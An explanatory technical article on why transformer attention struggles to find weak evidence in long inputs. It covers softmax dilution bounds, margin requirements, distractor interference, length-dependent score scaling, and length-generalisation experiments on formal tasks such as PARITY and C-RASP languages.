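# Why transformers miss weak signals in long inputs, and what this means for length generalisation and long reasoning

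## How a transformer looks for relevant text in a long input

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, using attention, an operation that lets each position in the sequence draw information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies almost all large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many of these models accept inputs as long as several books, but their answers often get worse as the input grows, especially when the answer depends on a few words that are hard to distinguish from the rest. The usual explanation lies in how attention is computed.

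### Tokens and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 steps. The model answers a question about a contract in the same way, with the contract and the question as the start of the text and the answer as its continuation.

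The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and lists a window of one million tokens for all the company's recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages, so a million tokens are about 2,500 pages. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot". It is generally agreed that this decline occurs, but its cause is disputed.

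### One attention head, step by step

Suppose the model has reached the last token of a question and must begin its answer, and the information it needs is somewhere earlier in the input. The unit that fetches this information is the attention head, which does five things.

1. It multiplies the vector (the list of numbers) that represents the current token by a learned matrix. The result is the *query*, which encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position.
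2. It multiplies the vector of every available token by two other learned matrices. This yields a *key*, which the query can match, and a *value*, which is the information the token passes on.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply entry by entry, then add up) and scales it down. This is the *attention score*.
4. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, with a function called *softmax*. A token's share is its *attention weight*.
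5. It adds up all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum is the head's output.

In symbols, for a query $q$ and $T$ available tokens with keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$:

$$z_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{T}e^{z_l}},\qquad o=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\alpha_j v_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the score, $\alpha_j$ the weight, $o$ the output and $d_k$ the number of entries in a key. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, so the formula divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for training to make much progress.

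The arithmetic below uses made-up scores for a five-token input, "The code is 7391 ?". The query comes from the question mark.

| Token | Score $z$ | $e^z$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.0 | 3.9% |
| code | 1 | 2.7 | 10.5% |
| is | 0 | 1.0 | 3.9% |
| 7391 | 3 | 20.1 | 77.8% |
| ? | 0 | 1.0 | 3.9% |
| Sum | | 25.8 | 100% |

If the value of "7391" were the single number 10 and all other values were 0, the head would output 7.8, which is most of the code's value.

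The *margin* is the gap between the wanted token's score and the scores of the other tokens. In the example, it is 2 over the next-highest score and 3 over the rest. Softmax uses exponentials, so a gap of 3 makes one weight about twenty times another. But no token with a finite score gets a weight of exactly zero. Adding 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 raises the sum of the exponentials from 25.8 to 1,025.8, so the weight of "7391" falls from 78% to 2%, even though its score is still 3. This is called *dilution*, or dispersion. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that it must eventually happen under fairly general conditions. At a weight of 2%, the output mixes a little of the evidence with an average of everything else, but the rest of the network may still recover the code if that average doesn't interfere much.

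### Many heads, many layers, and the order of words

A transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that one can follow grammar while another matches names. Attention links any two positions in one step, however far apart they are, but averaging over positions reduces resolution. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer with eight heads to counteract this loss, which is directly relevant to long inputs.

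A small network then takes the joined outputs of the heads and processes each position separately. The heads and this network make up a layer, and the original transformer had six layers for reading the input and six for writing the output. Each layer works on the results of the one below, so information can travel in stages. For example, a token that comes after the evidence may absorb it in one layer and pass it on to the end of the text in a higher one. A low attention weight between the last token and the evidence therefore does not prove that the evidence was lost.

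In models that generate text, a head can use only the current token and those before it. The *causal mask* enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. If a user pastes in a report and puts a question after it, the model computes the report's keys and values without using the question. It can use the question to search the report only when it processes the tokens of the question and the answer.

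The formula does not depend on word order, so shuffling the earlier tokens along with their keys and values leaves the weighted sum unchanged. A *position encoding* adds information about where each token is, or how far apart two tokens are. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector, partly because they hoped it would also work on sequences longer than those in training. Later designs mostly use other encodings, still in the hope that they will work on longer sequences. A position encoding that handles unfamiliar distances badly is another possible reason for failure on long inputs.

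### What makes a signal weak

The *evidence* is the tokens that the right answer depends on. Many papers call these tokens the needle, as in a needle in a haystack. Evidence is a weak signal when any of three things makes it hard to pick out.

The relevant text may be a very small part of a long input. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, generated logs of bank transfers with exactly one faulty entry. In their printed sample, a transfer of $2,925 from an account holding $2,909 leaves a balance of minus $16, and the model must name both the fault (a negative balance) and the transaction (the fourth). The logs ranged from 25 to 500 operations, so the faulty entry could be as little as one in 500. The proportion can be similarly small in naturally occurring texts. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, collected 6,550 questions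 about long texts of this kind and found that the supporting evidence made up a median of 0.66% of the text, which would be 660 tokens in a document of 100,000.

The relevant text may score only slightly higher than other text. In a long email thread about rent, for example, one message might contain the figure a landlord and tenant agreed on, while twelve others propose different figures in nearly the same words. Even if the right message scores highest, it gets at most 12% of the attention weight if the other twelve each score half a point lower. Text that resembles or contradicts the evidence in this way is *competing text*, and its pieces are *distractors*. Added text unrelated to the question is *neutral filler*.

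Or the link between the question and the evidence may be indirect. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a book in which one sentence mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. The sentence and the question share no key word, so only someone who knows that brandade contains fish can connect them. The NoLiMa ("No Literal Matching") test consists of 58 such pairs. In one, cited in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text places Yuki next to the Semper Opera House and the question asks who has been to Dresden.

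The three often occur together. For example, one of the faults in the bank logs is a payment that went through twice. The second entry is short and looks like all the others, and the only way to tell that it is wrong is to compare it with the first.

### Finding the evidence, using it, and combining it

A model can find the evidence and still get the answer wrong. In an example from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025), x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, x3 is x2 plus 46, and the model is asked for x3. When the question directly follows the problem, the model answers 146. When 25,000 spaces separate them, it restates every condition correctly and works out that x2 is 100, but then concludes that it cannot determine x3 because it lacks the value of x2.

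How often a model finds the relevant text depends on what counts as finding it. Du and colleagues count the evidence as found if the model can recite it word for word. This is a strict test of access, but they ran it separately from the test of problem-solving, so it shows that the model could retrieve the evidence but not whether it did so while solving the problem. Banerjee and colleagues ask for the answer and the supporting line numbers in a single response, and score both. A right answer with a wrong line suggests a guess, while a right line with a wrong answer suggests that the model found the evidence but failed to use it. Bansal and colleagues look inside the network and count the evidence as found when the attention weight on it reaches a set threshold. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another, so two papers that appear to contradict each other about "retrieval" may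 be measuring different things.

Questions also differ in how much the model has to find. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, illustrate this with the Wikipedia article on New York City. The model needs only one snippet to answer what the city's population is. It needs at least two passages from different places to answer whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy, and a good part of the article to answer what makes the city prominent in the world. They call the amount of necessary information *scope* and the difficulty of finding it *dispersion*, a term also used for dilution, which is a different problem.

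Qin and colleagues measure scope as the evidence's share of all tokens, and dispersion as the share of irrelevant tokens that lie between the first and last pieces of evidence. If two passages of 50 tokens each mark the ends of an 8,000-token stretch in a 10,000-token document, then 7,900 of the 9,900 irrelevant tokens lie between them, and dispersion is 0.8. Dispersion measured this way depends only on position, so it leaves out obscure wording, which Goldman and colleagues also counted, and indirect links such as the one between a vegan and a fish dish. Qin and colleagues also measure *reasoning depth*, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. To say which of two films came out first, a model looks up two dates, which counts as one step because the lookups are independent, and then compares them, which is a second step. In their data, extra length reduced performance more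 when the evidence was broad or scattered, so a test with one decisive passage can overstate how well a model handles long inputs.

### Longer than the training inputs, or merely long

*Length generalisation* means doing a task correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Veličković and colleagues test this by training a small network to pick out the largest item in sets of at most 16, then giving it larger sets. The rule for finding a maximum is the same at every size, and the answer always depends on one item. If the network fails on larger sets, it learned a method that works only at the sizes it was trained on.

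Unfamiliar length cannot fully explain a model's failures on inputs within the range of lengths it was trained on. For example, a model whose training included texts of 100,000 tokens may still do worse on 30,000 tokens than on 1,000. In practice, failures within and beyond the trained range are hard to tell apart, because the advertised window is only the amount of text a model accepts. It does not show how many training texts were that long, or how often anything near their end depended on something near their beginning. Banerjee and colleagues note that such long-range dependencies are rare in the text collections used for training. A model may therefore have seen many long inputs but had little practice at searching them.

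### The model's own reasoning as input

Many current models write a *reasoning trace* before they answer. In this text, which is often hidden from the user, they break down the problem and try out approaches. According to OpenAI, a trace takes up between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens in the context window. The attention formula treats these tokens like any others. The model appends each one to the input as it writes it, and the softmax for every later token includes it. If a document has $T$ tokens and the trace has $M$, the model starts its answer with an input of $T+M$ tokens. Some models also keep traces from earlier turns. Anthropic retains them by default in conversations with its recent models, where they count as input.

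A reasoning trace could help with a weak signal, because a model that copies the faulty bank entry into its reasoning then has the evidence nearby and stated plainly. It could also hurt, because ten thousand tokens of unfinished reasoning about bank entries would compete with the evidence in the softmax, and many of them would be similar to it.

### Three suspects

An ordinary long document has more tokens than a short one, it usually has more passages that resemble the evidence, and the model has been trained on fewer documents of that length. Any of these differences could lower the model's score. Du and colleagues hold that length does harm by itself, in which case even blank padding should lower the score. If competing text is the cause, blank padding should be nearly harmless, and a few passages that closely resemble the evidence should lower the score more than many pages of filler.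 If the cause is too little training, training on the right long examples should largely fix the problem without any change to the attention formula.

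## What mathematics proves about attention over long inputs

A theorem supports the suspicion that length alone does harm. Softmax divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens it receives, so if the scores stay within a fixed range, every weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows. The theorem does not show how long an input must be before this leads to wrong answers, and that length varies enormously between attention heads.

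### Why every weight must shrink

Veličković and colleagues consider a head that scores $T$ tokens (many papers write $n$) and assume that every score lies between two fixed numbers, $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$, however long the input. The difference, $\delta = z_{\max}-z_{\min}$, is the *spread*. Their argument then takes only three steps.

1. A token's weight is its own exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Its own exponential is at most $e^{z_{\max}}$.
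2. The sum has $T$ terms, each at least $e^{z_{\min}}$, so it is at least $T e^{z_{\min}}$.
3. The weight is therefore at most $e^{z_{\max}}/(T e^{z_{\min}})$, which equals $e^{\delta}/T$.

Swapping the highest and lowest scores gives a lower limit in the same way:

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{T}\;\le\;\alpha_j\;\le\;\frac{e^{\delta}}{T}$$

Since $\delta$ does not depend on $T$, doubling the length halves both limits, so the attention weights on the best and worst matches both shrink in proportion to $1/T$.

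### Why the scores stay within bounds

Veličković and colleagues examine which vectors a standard transformer can produce, and prove that its attention scores cannot grow with the length of the input. If they could, the lemma would be of little use.

A vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite list and fit inside a region of limited size. The small network in each layer is a continuous function, so it maps a closed region of limited size to another such region. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which always lies inside the smallest convex region that contains them, however many there are. So at every layer the vectors stay inside a region whose size depends on the trained matrices and not on the length of the input. The same is true of queries and keys, so their dot products have a fixed maximum and minimum.

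For any threshold $\varepsilon > 0$, every weight therefore falls below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ exceeds $e^{\delta}/\varepsilon$. A head may be sharp at every length in its training data and still disperse its attention at some greater length.

The theorem applies to heads that attend to the whole input. It does not apply to a head that sees only the latest thousand tokens, because that head's sum never has more than a thousand terms. Nor does it apply to a head whose scores are multiplied by a factor that grows with $T$, because the spread of those scores has no fixed limit. The theorem still holds with position encodings whose entries stay bounded, such as the original sine and cosine encodings.

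The spread depends mostly on how large the entries in the query and key matrices are. Transformers usually apply *layer normalisation*, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so a head can get a wide spread only from large matrix entries. Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why training keeps these entries moderate: extreme confidence leads to a high loss on wrongly labelled training examples, and once a head is already sharp, the gradient that would lower the other scores further almost disappears. Forcing the entries to be larger encourages overfitting and makes the wrong token more likely to get the highest score.

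### How far measured spreads reach

Computer number formats allow spreads so large that the bound would rule out almost nothing, so Veličković and colleagues measured the spread directly. They gave a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open models from Google, and recorded the spread in every head. It averaged 5.69 in the smaller model, ranging from 2.28 to 14.78, and 5.82 in the larger one, ranging from 0.09 to 32.74.

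The most favourable case for a single token is that it has the top score and all the others share the bottom score. Its weight is then

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+T-1}$$

and it drops below one half when $T-1$ exceeds $e^{\delta}$. The table applies this formula to the measured spreads.

| Head | Spread | Highest possible weight at 4,000 tokens | At 1,000,000 tokens | Majority lost near |
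|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, narrowest | 2.28 | 0.2% | 0.001% | 11 tokens |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 6.9% | 0.03% | 300 tokens |
| Gemma 2B, widest | 14.78 | 99.8% | 72% | 2.6 million tokens |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 7.8% | 0.03% | 340 tokens |
| Gemma 7B, widest | 32.74 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 165 trillion tokens |

A head with the average spread could not have given any token in that file more than about 7% of its attention. Dilution is already unavoidable for such a head at the length of a short email. The widest head in the same small model could in principle avoid it, keeping most of its attention on one token even in an input of more than two million tokens, about twice the context windows that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer.

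A model may need only a few sharp heads to find the evidence, so the average across heads could make the problem look worse than it is. On the other hand, the formula assumes that every other token has the lowest score, while in real text many tokens score somewhere in between. The spreads also come from one file, and another text could produce wider ones, so they don't establish the limits that the theorem refers to.

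### The margin the evidence needs

Tokens in between bring in the margin of the evidence. Bansal and colleagues prove two things about it. The first concerns near-ties. If at least $m$ other tokens score no more than $\Delta$ below the evidence, then

$$\alpha_{\text{evidence}}\le\frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

Suppose that one token in a hundred has an attention score within 2 points of the evidence's score. An input of 1,000 tokens then contains 10 such tokens, and even if the evidence has the highest score, it can get at most 42% of the attention. With the same scores, the limit falls to 6.9% at 10,000 tokens and 0.7% at 100,000.

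The crucial assumption is that the number of near-ties grows in proportion to the length of the text. This is reasonable for a bank log, where each new line looks like the faulty one, but much less so for a novel with a telephone number hidden in it, where another hundred pages may add no near-ties.

Their second result gives the margin that guarantees a given share of attention. Suppose all $T-1$ other tokens score exactly $g$ below the evidence, which is the worst arrangement for a margin of $g$. The weight of the evidence is then $1/(1+(T-1)e^{-g})$. It reaches one half when $(T-1)e^{-g}=1$, that is, when

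$$g=\log(T-1)$$

with the natural logarithm. This comes to 6.9 at 1,000 tokens, 9.2 at 10,000 and 13.8 at a million. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3, and holding 90% of the attention instead of half adds another 2.2 at every length.

The margin cannot be larger than the spread, so a Gemma 2B head with the average spread of 5.69 fails to meet the requirement before the input reaches 1,000 tokens. The necessary margin grows logarithmically with input length, so going from 1,000 tokens to a million only doubles it. But a trained model's matrices are fixed, and a longer input does not by itself raise the score of the evidence.

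A margin of $\log(T-1)$ is also more than most texts require. If one distractor in a million-token text scores 2 points below the evidence and every other token scores 20 points below, the evidence gets 88% of the attention, although its margin over the nearest distractor is far short of $\log(T-1) \approx 13.8$. A margin of $\log(T-1)$ is always enough, but it is necessary only when all the other tokens score as high as the nearest distractor.

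### Overtaken as well as thinned out

In the cases above, the evidence still has the highest score, but its share of attention shrinks. A long input can also contain a distractor that scores higher than the evidence. The highest distractor score tends to rise with the number of distractors, even if the average stays the same, just as the tallest of 10,000 people is usually taller than the tallest of 100.

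Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) turn this into a theorem in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They treat the scores of $N$ distractors as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and assume that the evidence's score never exceeds a fixed value $s$. One draw stays below $s$ with probability $\Phi(s/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so all $N$ stay below it with probability $\Phi(s/\sigma)^N$. If any distractor scores above $s$, it gets more attention than the evidence, which is left with less than half of the total.

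If the attention score of the evidence is three standard deviations above the average distractor's, the evidence has an 87% chance of outscoring all of 100 distractors. The chance falls to 26% with 1,000 distractors and to about one in a million with 10,000.

To get from attention to answers, Ghaffari and colleagues assume that a model does no better than some base rate $a_0$, such as guessing, whenever the evidence gets less than a set share of the attention. With that share at one half, accuracy obeys

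$$A_N\le a_0+(1-a_0)\,\Phi(s/\sigma)^N$$

and sinks to the base rate as $N$ grows. Only a score that rises at least as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ can prevent this. The formula gives 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 distractors and 5.3 for a million, slightly more than the true average of the highest draw (3.2 and 4.9).

This can look milder than the logarithmic requirement because it only concerns whether a distractor outscores the evidence, not how much attention the evidence gets. With $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 distractors, evidence that scores 4.3 will usually be the top token. But its exponential is 74 and the distractors' exponentials add up to about 16,500, so it gets 0.4% of the attention. If distractor scores are close together, the main danger is that attention is spread thinly across many tokens, whereas if they vary widely, it is that a few distractors score very high.

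The two dangers need different repairs. Dividing all scores by a number below one before the softmax (a lower *temperature*) makes attention sharper. This helps when the evidence has the highest score but many other tokens dilute its weight. If a distractor has the highest score, sharper attention makes the error worse. For this reason, Veličković and colleagues advise against setting the temperature of a trained model to zero.

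Ghaffari and colleagues define $N$ as the *effective* distractor count, which includes only distractors with a realistic chance of scoring near the evidence. It can therefore differ from the length of the input. A page of near-copies may add a lot more to $N$ than blank padding, which may add nothing. The theorem therefore supports competing text as the cause of missed evidence at least as much as it supports length.

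They also checked whether real attention fits their mathematical model. In Gemma 3 4B they hid a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences, ran ten trials at each size, and added up the attention that each distractor sentence received in each of 272 heads. The logarithms of these totals were clearly not normally distributed, and at 100 sentences they were not independent either. The highest standardised value averaged 2.31, 4.18 and 3.02 at the three sizes, compared with the formula's predictions of 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04. Llama 3 8B was closer to the predictions overall, with averages of 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96.

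The growth therefore roughly matches the prediction in one model and is irregular in the other, and the inputs tested were far shorter than the lengths in dispute. Gemma found the code in all 30 trials, so the rising maximum had not yet caused any errors.

### Scaling the scores with the length

If the necessary margin grows like $\log T$, one remedy is to multiply every score by a factor that also grows like $\log T$. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* that this growth rate is right for a simplified model.

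In the simplest version, each of $T$ tokens has a score of 1 with itself and the same score $\rho$, between 0 and 1, with every other token. The factor is $c\log T$. Since $e^{c\log T}=T^{c}$, a token's own exponential is $T^{c}$, while those of all the other tokens add up to about $T^{1+c\rho}$. For large $T$ the term with the larger exponent takes nearly everything, and the balance tips at

$$c=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

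With $\rho=0.5$, the tipping point is $c=2$. In an input of 10,000 tokens, the share of a token's attention that goes to itself is 1% at $c=1$, 50% at $c=2$ and 99% at $c=3$. In an input of a million tokens, the shares are 0.1%, 50% and 99.9%. The switch becomes more abrupt as the input gets longer, which is why Chen and colleagues describe it as a phase transition. This is another form of the margin requirement, because the gap between a token's own score and the rest is $c(1-\rho)\log T$, which equals $\log T$ exactly at the tipping point.

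Below the tipping point, every token receives the same average, and after one layer all the vectors point in the same direction. The gradient through the attention layer also vanishes, so training can hardly correct this. Real transformers reduce the effect with *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, but in the model the vectors still move closer together. Far above the tipping point, each token attends only to itself, and the layer passes no information between tokens. When some pairs of tokens are more alike than others, the intermediate range a designer would want can exist, in which each token attends to the few that resemble it most.

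The model is very different from a search for evidence. Its query, key and value matrices leave the tokens unchanged, and each token's best match is itself. The version with equal scores also needs vectors with at least as many entries as there are tokens. Chen and colleagues relax this requirement by letting the scores vary within a range, and the logarithm still appears in their result.

How fast the factor multiplying the attention scores must grow with input length $T$ depends on the assumptions. If the scores are independent normal draws, as in the model of Ghaffari and colleagues, the gap between the highest scores and the average widens as the input grows, so a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ is enough. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that the factor must grow like $T^{2/(d-1)}$ when keys are scattered at random over a sphere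 in $d$ dimensions.

The reason is that a longer input puts more keys close to a perfect match with the query, which is the highest possible score on a sphere, so the gaps between the best scores shrink. A factor of $\beta$ separates only keys whose scores differ by about $1/\beta$ or more. The number of keys whose scores are within $1/\beta$ of a perfect match is proportional to $T\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$. If this number grows without limit, the head averages over ever more keys. If it shrinks to zero, the single nearest key gets all the attention, whether or not it is the evidence. The law comes from holding this number constant.

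The three laws require very different increases in the factor. Between 1,000 tokens and a million, it has to double under the logarithmic law and rise by 41% under the square-root law. Under the law for the sphere, it has to rise 32-fold in five dimensions but only 11% in 128. Bruno and colleagues see no contradiction, since each law follows from a different arrangement of the competing scores. Determining which arrangement a trained model has requires measurement. Several model families nevertheless already use a logarithmic factor, and the discussion of altered attention covers their results.

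### One symbol among many

The oldest results concern formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. Hahn (2019) studied two of them in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. One contains the strings in which round and square brackets nest correctly. The other, PARITY, contains the strings of zeros and ones with an even number of ones, so changing any one symbol changes whether a string belongs to it.

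Hahn first considers *hard attention*, in which a head attends only to the position with the highest score. His proof fixes a small fraction of the symbols, chosen so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the unfixed symbols, however long the string is. Flipping one of the other unfixed symbols changes the correct answer but not the output, so no hard-attention transformer of fixed size can recognise PARITY at every length.

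A hard-attention head can still find a single odd symbol. Hahn notes that it can check whether a string of any length consists only of ones by attending to a zero if there is one. The limit applies to tasks in which almost every symbol matters, so it doesn't cover a search for one clearly marked item.

Hahn also proved that changing one input symbol changes the output of a softmax transformer by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$, as restated in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022). This fits the dispersion lemma, because the changed symbol gets little weight at the position where the network produces its answer, and smooth layers can magnify a difference only by a fixed factor. The network may still classify every string correctly, but when one symbol decides the answer, its probabilities for yes and no both approach one half as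 $T$ grows.

### A small weight can still decide the answer

Chiang and Cholak show how much room this leaves. One of their examples, FIRST, is the set of strings that begin with a one. They choose the network's weights by hand so that the last attention head receives a value of $+\tfrac12$ from the first position if it holds a one, $-\tfrac12$ if it holds a zero, and exactly zero from every other position. The output is

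$$\text{output}=\pm\frac12\cdot\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+T-1}$$

where $c$ is the score of the first position and all the other scores are zero. The weight shrinks as the lemma demands, but no other token pushes the output the wrong way, so its sign is correct at every length. With $c=5$, the network gives the right answer a probability of 51.6% at 1,000 tokens and 50.002% at a million. It is barely confident and always right.

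They also build a two-layer network for PARITY. The first layer computes the proportion of ones and marks the position whose index equals the number of ones, and the second checks whether that position is odd or even. Both networks classified random strings of up to 1,000 symbols without error.

Layer normalisation can even restore the confidence, because it rescales vectors to a standard size and so can turn a tiny difference into a full-sized one. Hahn's result does not rule this out, because it assumes smooth functions, and exact normalisation is not smooth near zero. In practice, software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the confidence decline with length again, though less than without normalisation.

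Training may not find a network even if someone can construct it. Chiang and Cholak could not train transformers to recognise PARITY, and those they trained on FIRST had trouble with strings longer than the ones in training.

The network for FIRST also depends on the other values being exactly zero. Under the milder assumption that they are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, they partly cancel, and the average of $T$ such values typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of the evidence to this noise is about $e^{\delta}/\sqrt{T}$ in the most favourable case, where all the other tokens have the bottom score. For the average spread in Gemma 2B, the evidence loses its majority of the attention near 300 tokens but remains stronger than the noise until about 88,000, so a signal can be usable without receiving most of the attention.

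Competing text removes this advantage. If twenty emails repeat the same outdated rent, their value vectors point in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling.

### When two inputs become indistinguishable

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which also limits cancellation. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) trace language models' failures on simple copying and counting tasks to the vector of the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one. They describe how this vector loses information through *representational collapse*, in which different inputs produce nearly the same vector, and *over-squashing*, in which too much information has to pass into it.

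Veličković and colleagues use a related argument to show that dispersion must cause errors. Suppose the task is to find the highest item in an input with one high item and many copies of a low item. The head outputs a weighted average of the two values. Once the high item's weight is too small to register in the number format, this average is identical to the one for an input with only low items. The rest of the network then receives the same numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. If the weight shrinks somewhat more slowly than $1/T$, the error still occurs, but at a longer input length.

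How soon this happens depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the relative precision is 1/128, and a head with the average Gemma 2B spread is certain to reach this point by about 38,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, it is certain to do so by about 2.5 billion tokens. The loss comes from adding a tiny number to a much larger one, so the network for FIRST, in which the other values are zero, is largely safe from it.

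The proofs establish little about how dispersion spreads through the many layers of a real model. If every token attends to every other and there are no residual connections, one fully dispersed layer gives all tokens the same vector. All the scores in the next layer are then equal, and the lost information cannot be recovered. Residual connections and the causal mask prevent this because tokens keep distinct vectors, and later matrices can increase the differences between them again. Veličković and colleagues conclude that every head that attends to the whole input must eventually disperse, but that dispersion in one layer does not determine the input length at which the next layer disperses.

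The causal mask also makes it easier for evidence to reach the end of the text in stages. A token at position 510 has only 510 tokens in its softmax, even if the input continues for a million more, so evidence at position 500 can be copied to it as easily as in a one-page text. The last token's softmax still covers the whole input, but it can receive the evidence from any token that carries a copy, and the attention weights on all the copies add up.

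## Models trained on short inputs and tested on longer ones

Researchers test when dilution starts to cause mistakes by training a network on short inputs and then giving it longer ones that follow the same rule. These tests also reveal other causes of failure, such as positions that didn't appear in training and too little training in using distant text.

### Finding the largest item

Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to predict a property of the largest item in a set. A feed-forward network processes each item separately, the head averages the results, and a second feed-forward network makes the prediction from that average. They trained the network on sets of at most 16 items, then doubled the size of the test sets ten times. The accuracies below are averages over ten training runs.

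| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

At 16 items, the head puts nearly all its weight on the largest one. As the sets grow, the weight spreads to the next-largest items and becomes more even. Accuracy falls gradually and is still 97.1% at 32 items, so the network learned a method that works somewhat beyond its training sizes. The items have no order, so unfamiliar positions cannot be the cause of the decline. When Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a written list, attention in the model's first layer also spread out as the list grew.

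In this test, however, larger sets also have a smaller gap between the largest value and the next, because all the values come from the same range. If values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the gap would average 0.06 in a set of 16 but only 0.001 in a set of 1,024. With a smaller gap and more competing items, the model sometimes gives the wrong item the highest score. A correction that sharpens the softmax on larger sets raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%. This suggests that many of the errors came from ranking the items wrongly, although a better correction might have recovered more.

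### Which tasks carry over

Transformers generalise to longer inputs much better on some tasks than on others. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) try to predict which ones. They use RASP, a small programming language in which each line describes an operation that a transformer layer can perform, such as selecting all earlier positions that meet a condition and averaging their contents. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, lets a program compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but not do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving an index.

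*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs.

Whether models can copy strings longer than those they were trained on depends on whether the symbols repeat. If all the symbols in a string are different, the model can look up the symbol it has just written and write the one that followed it in the original. This works at any length, and models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string contains only two different symbols, the last one written appears in many places, so the model must keep track of its exact position in the original. Models trained on such strings failed on longer ones. Models also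 succeeded on longer inputs when counting upwards, sorting, and finding the most frequent symbol. On addition and parity (whether the number of ones is even), they did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the addition task so that it had a short program. They labelled the digits of the two numbers to show which ones to add together, and trained the model to write the sum starting from the last digit. Once the training sums had more than 40 digits, most models added 50-digit numbers perfectly. This is better evidence than sorting tasks into easy and hard, because a change based on the conjecture had the predicted effect.

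*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for C-RASP, a related language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can solve MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, by counting both letters and comparing the totals.

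Length generalisation fails on a task that uses strings of a, b and a neutral filler symbol e, and asks whether the last symbol other than e is a b. Counting the a's and b's doesn't show which came last, and C-RASP's rules about position reach back only a fixed distance, while the run of e's at the end can be any length. The task resembles searching a long document for evidence, such as the address a customer gave most recently, when hundreds of unrelated messages follow it.

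The theorem applies to a series of transformers with ever larger context windows. Each must give the right answer on all inputs up to half the length of its window and be nearly as simple as possible by a particular measure. If the task has a C-RASP program, then beyond some window size all these transformers are also right on inputs that fill the window. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one fails on some input, which rules it out once half the window is long enough to hold that input.

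Huang and colleagues then trained real models on 17 formal languages, using inputs of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The models generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program, but not on the other four. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what transformers of this kind can do, but says its guarantees assume an idealised form of learning.

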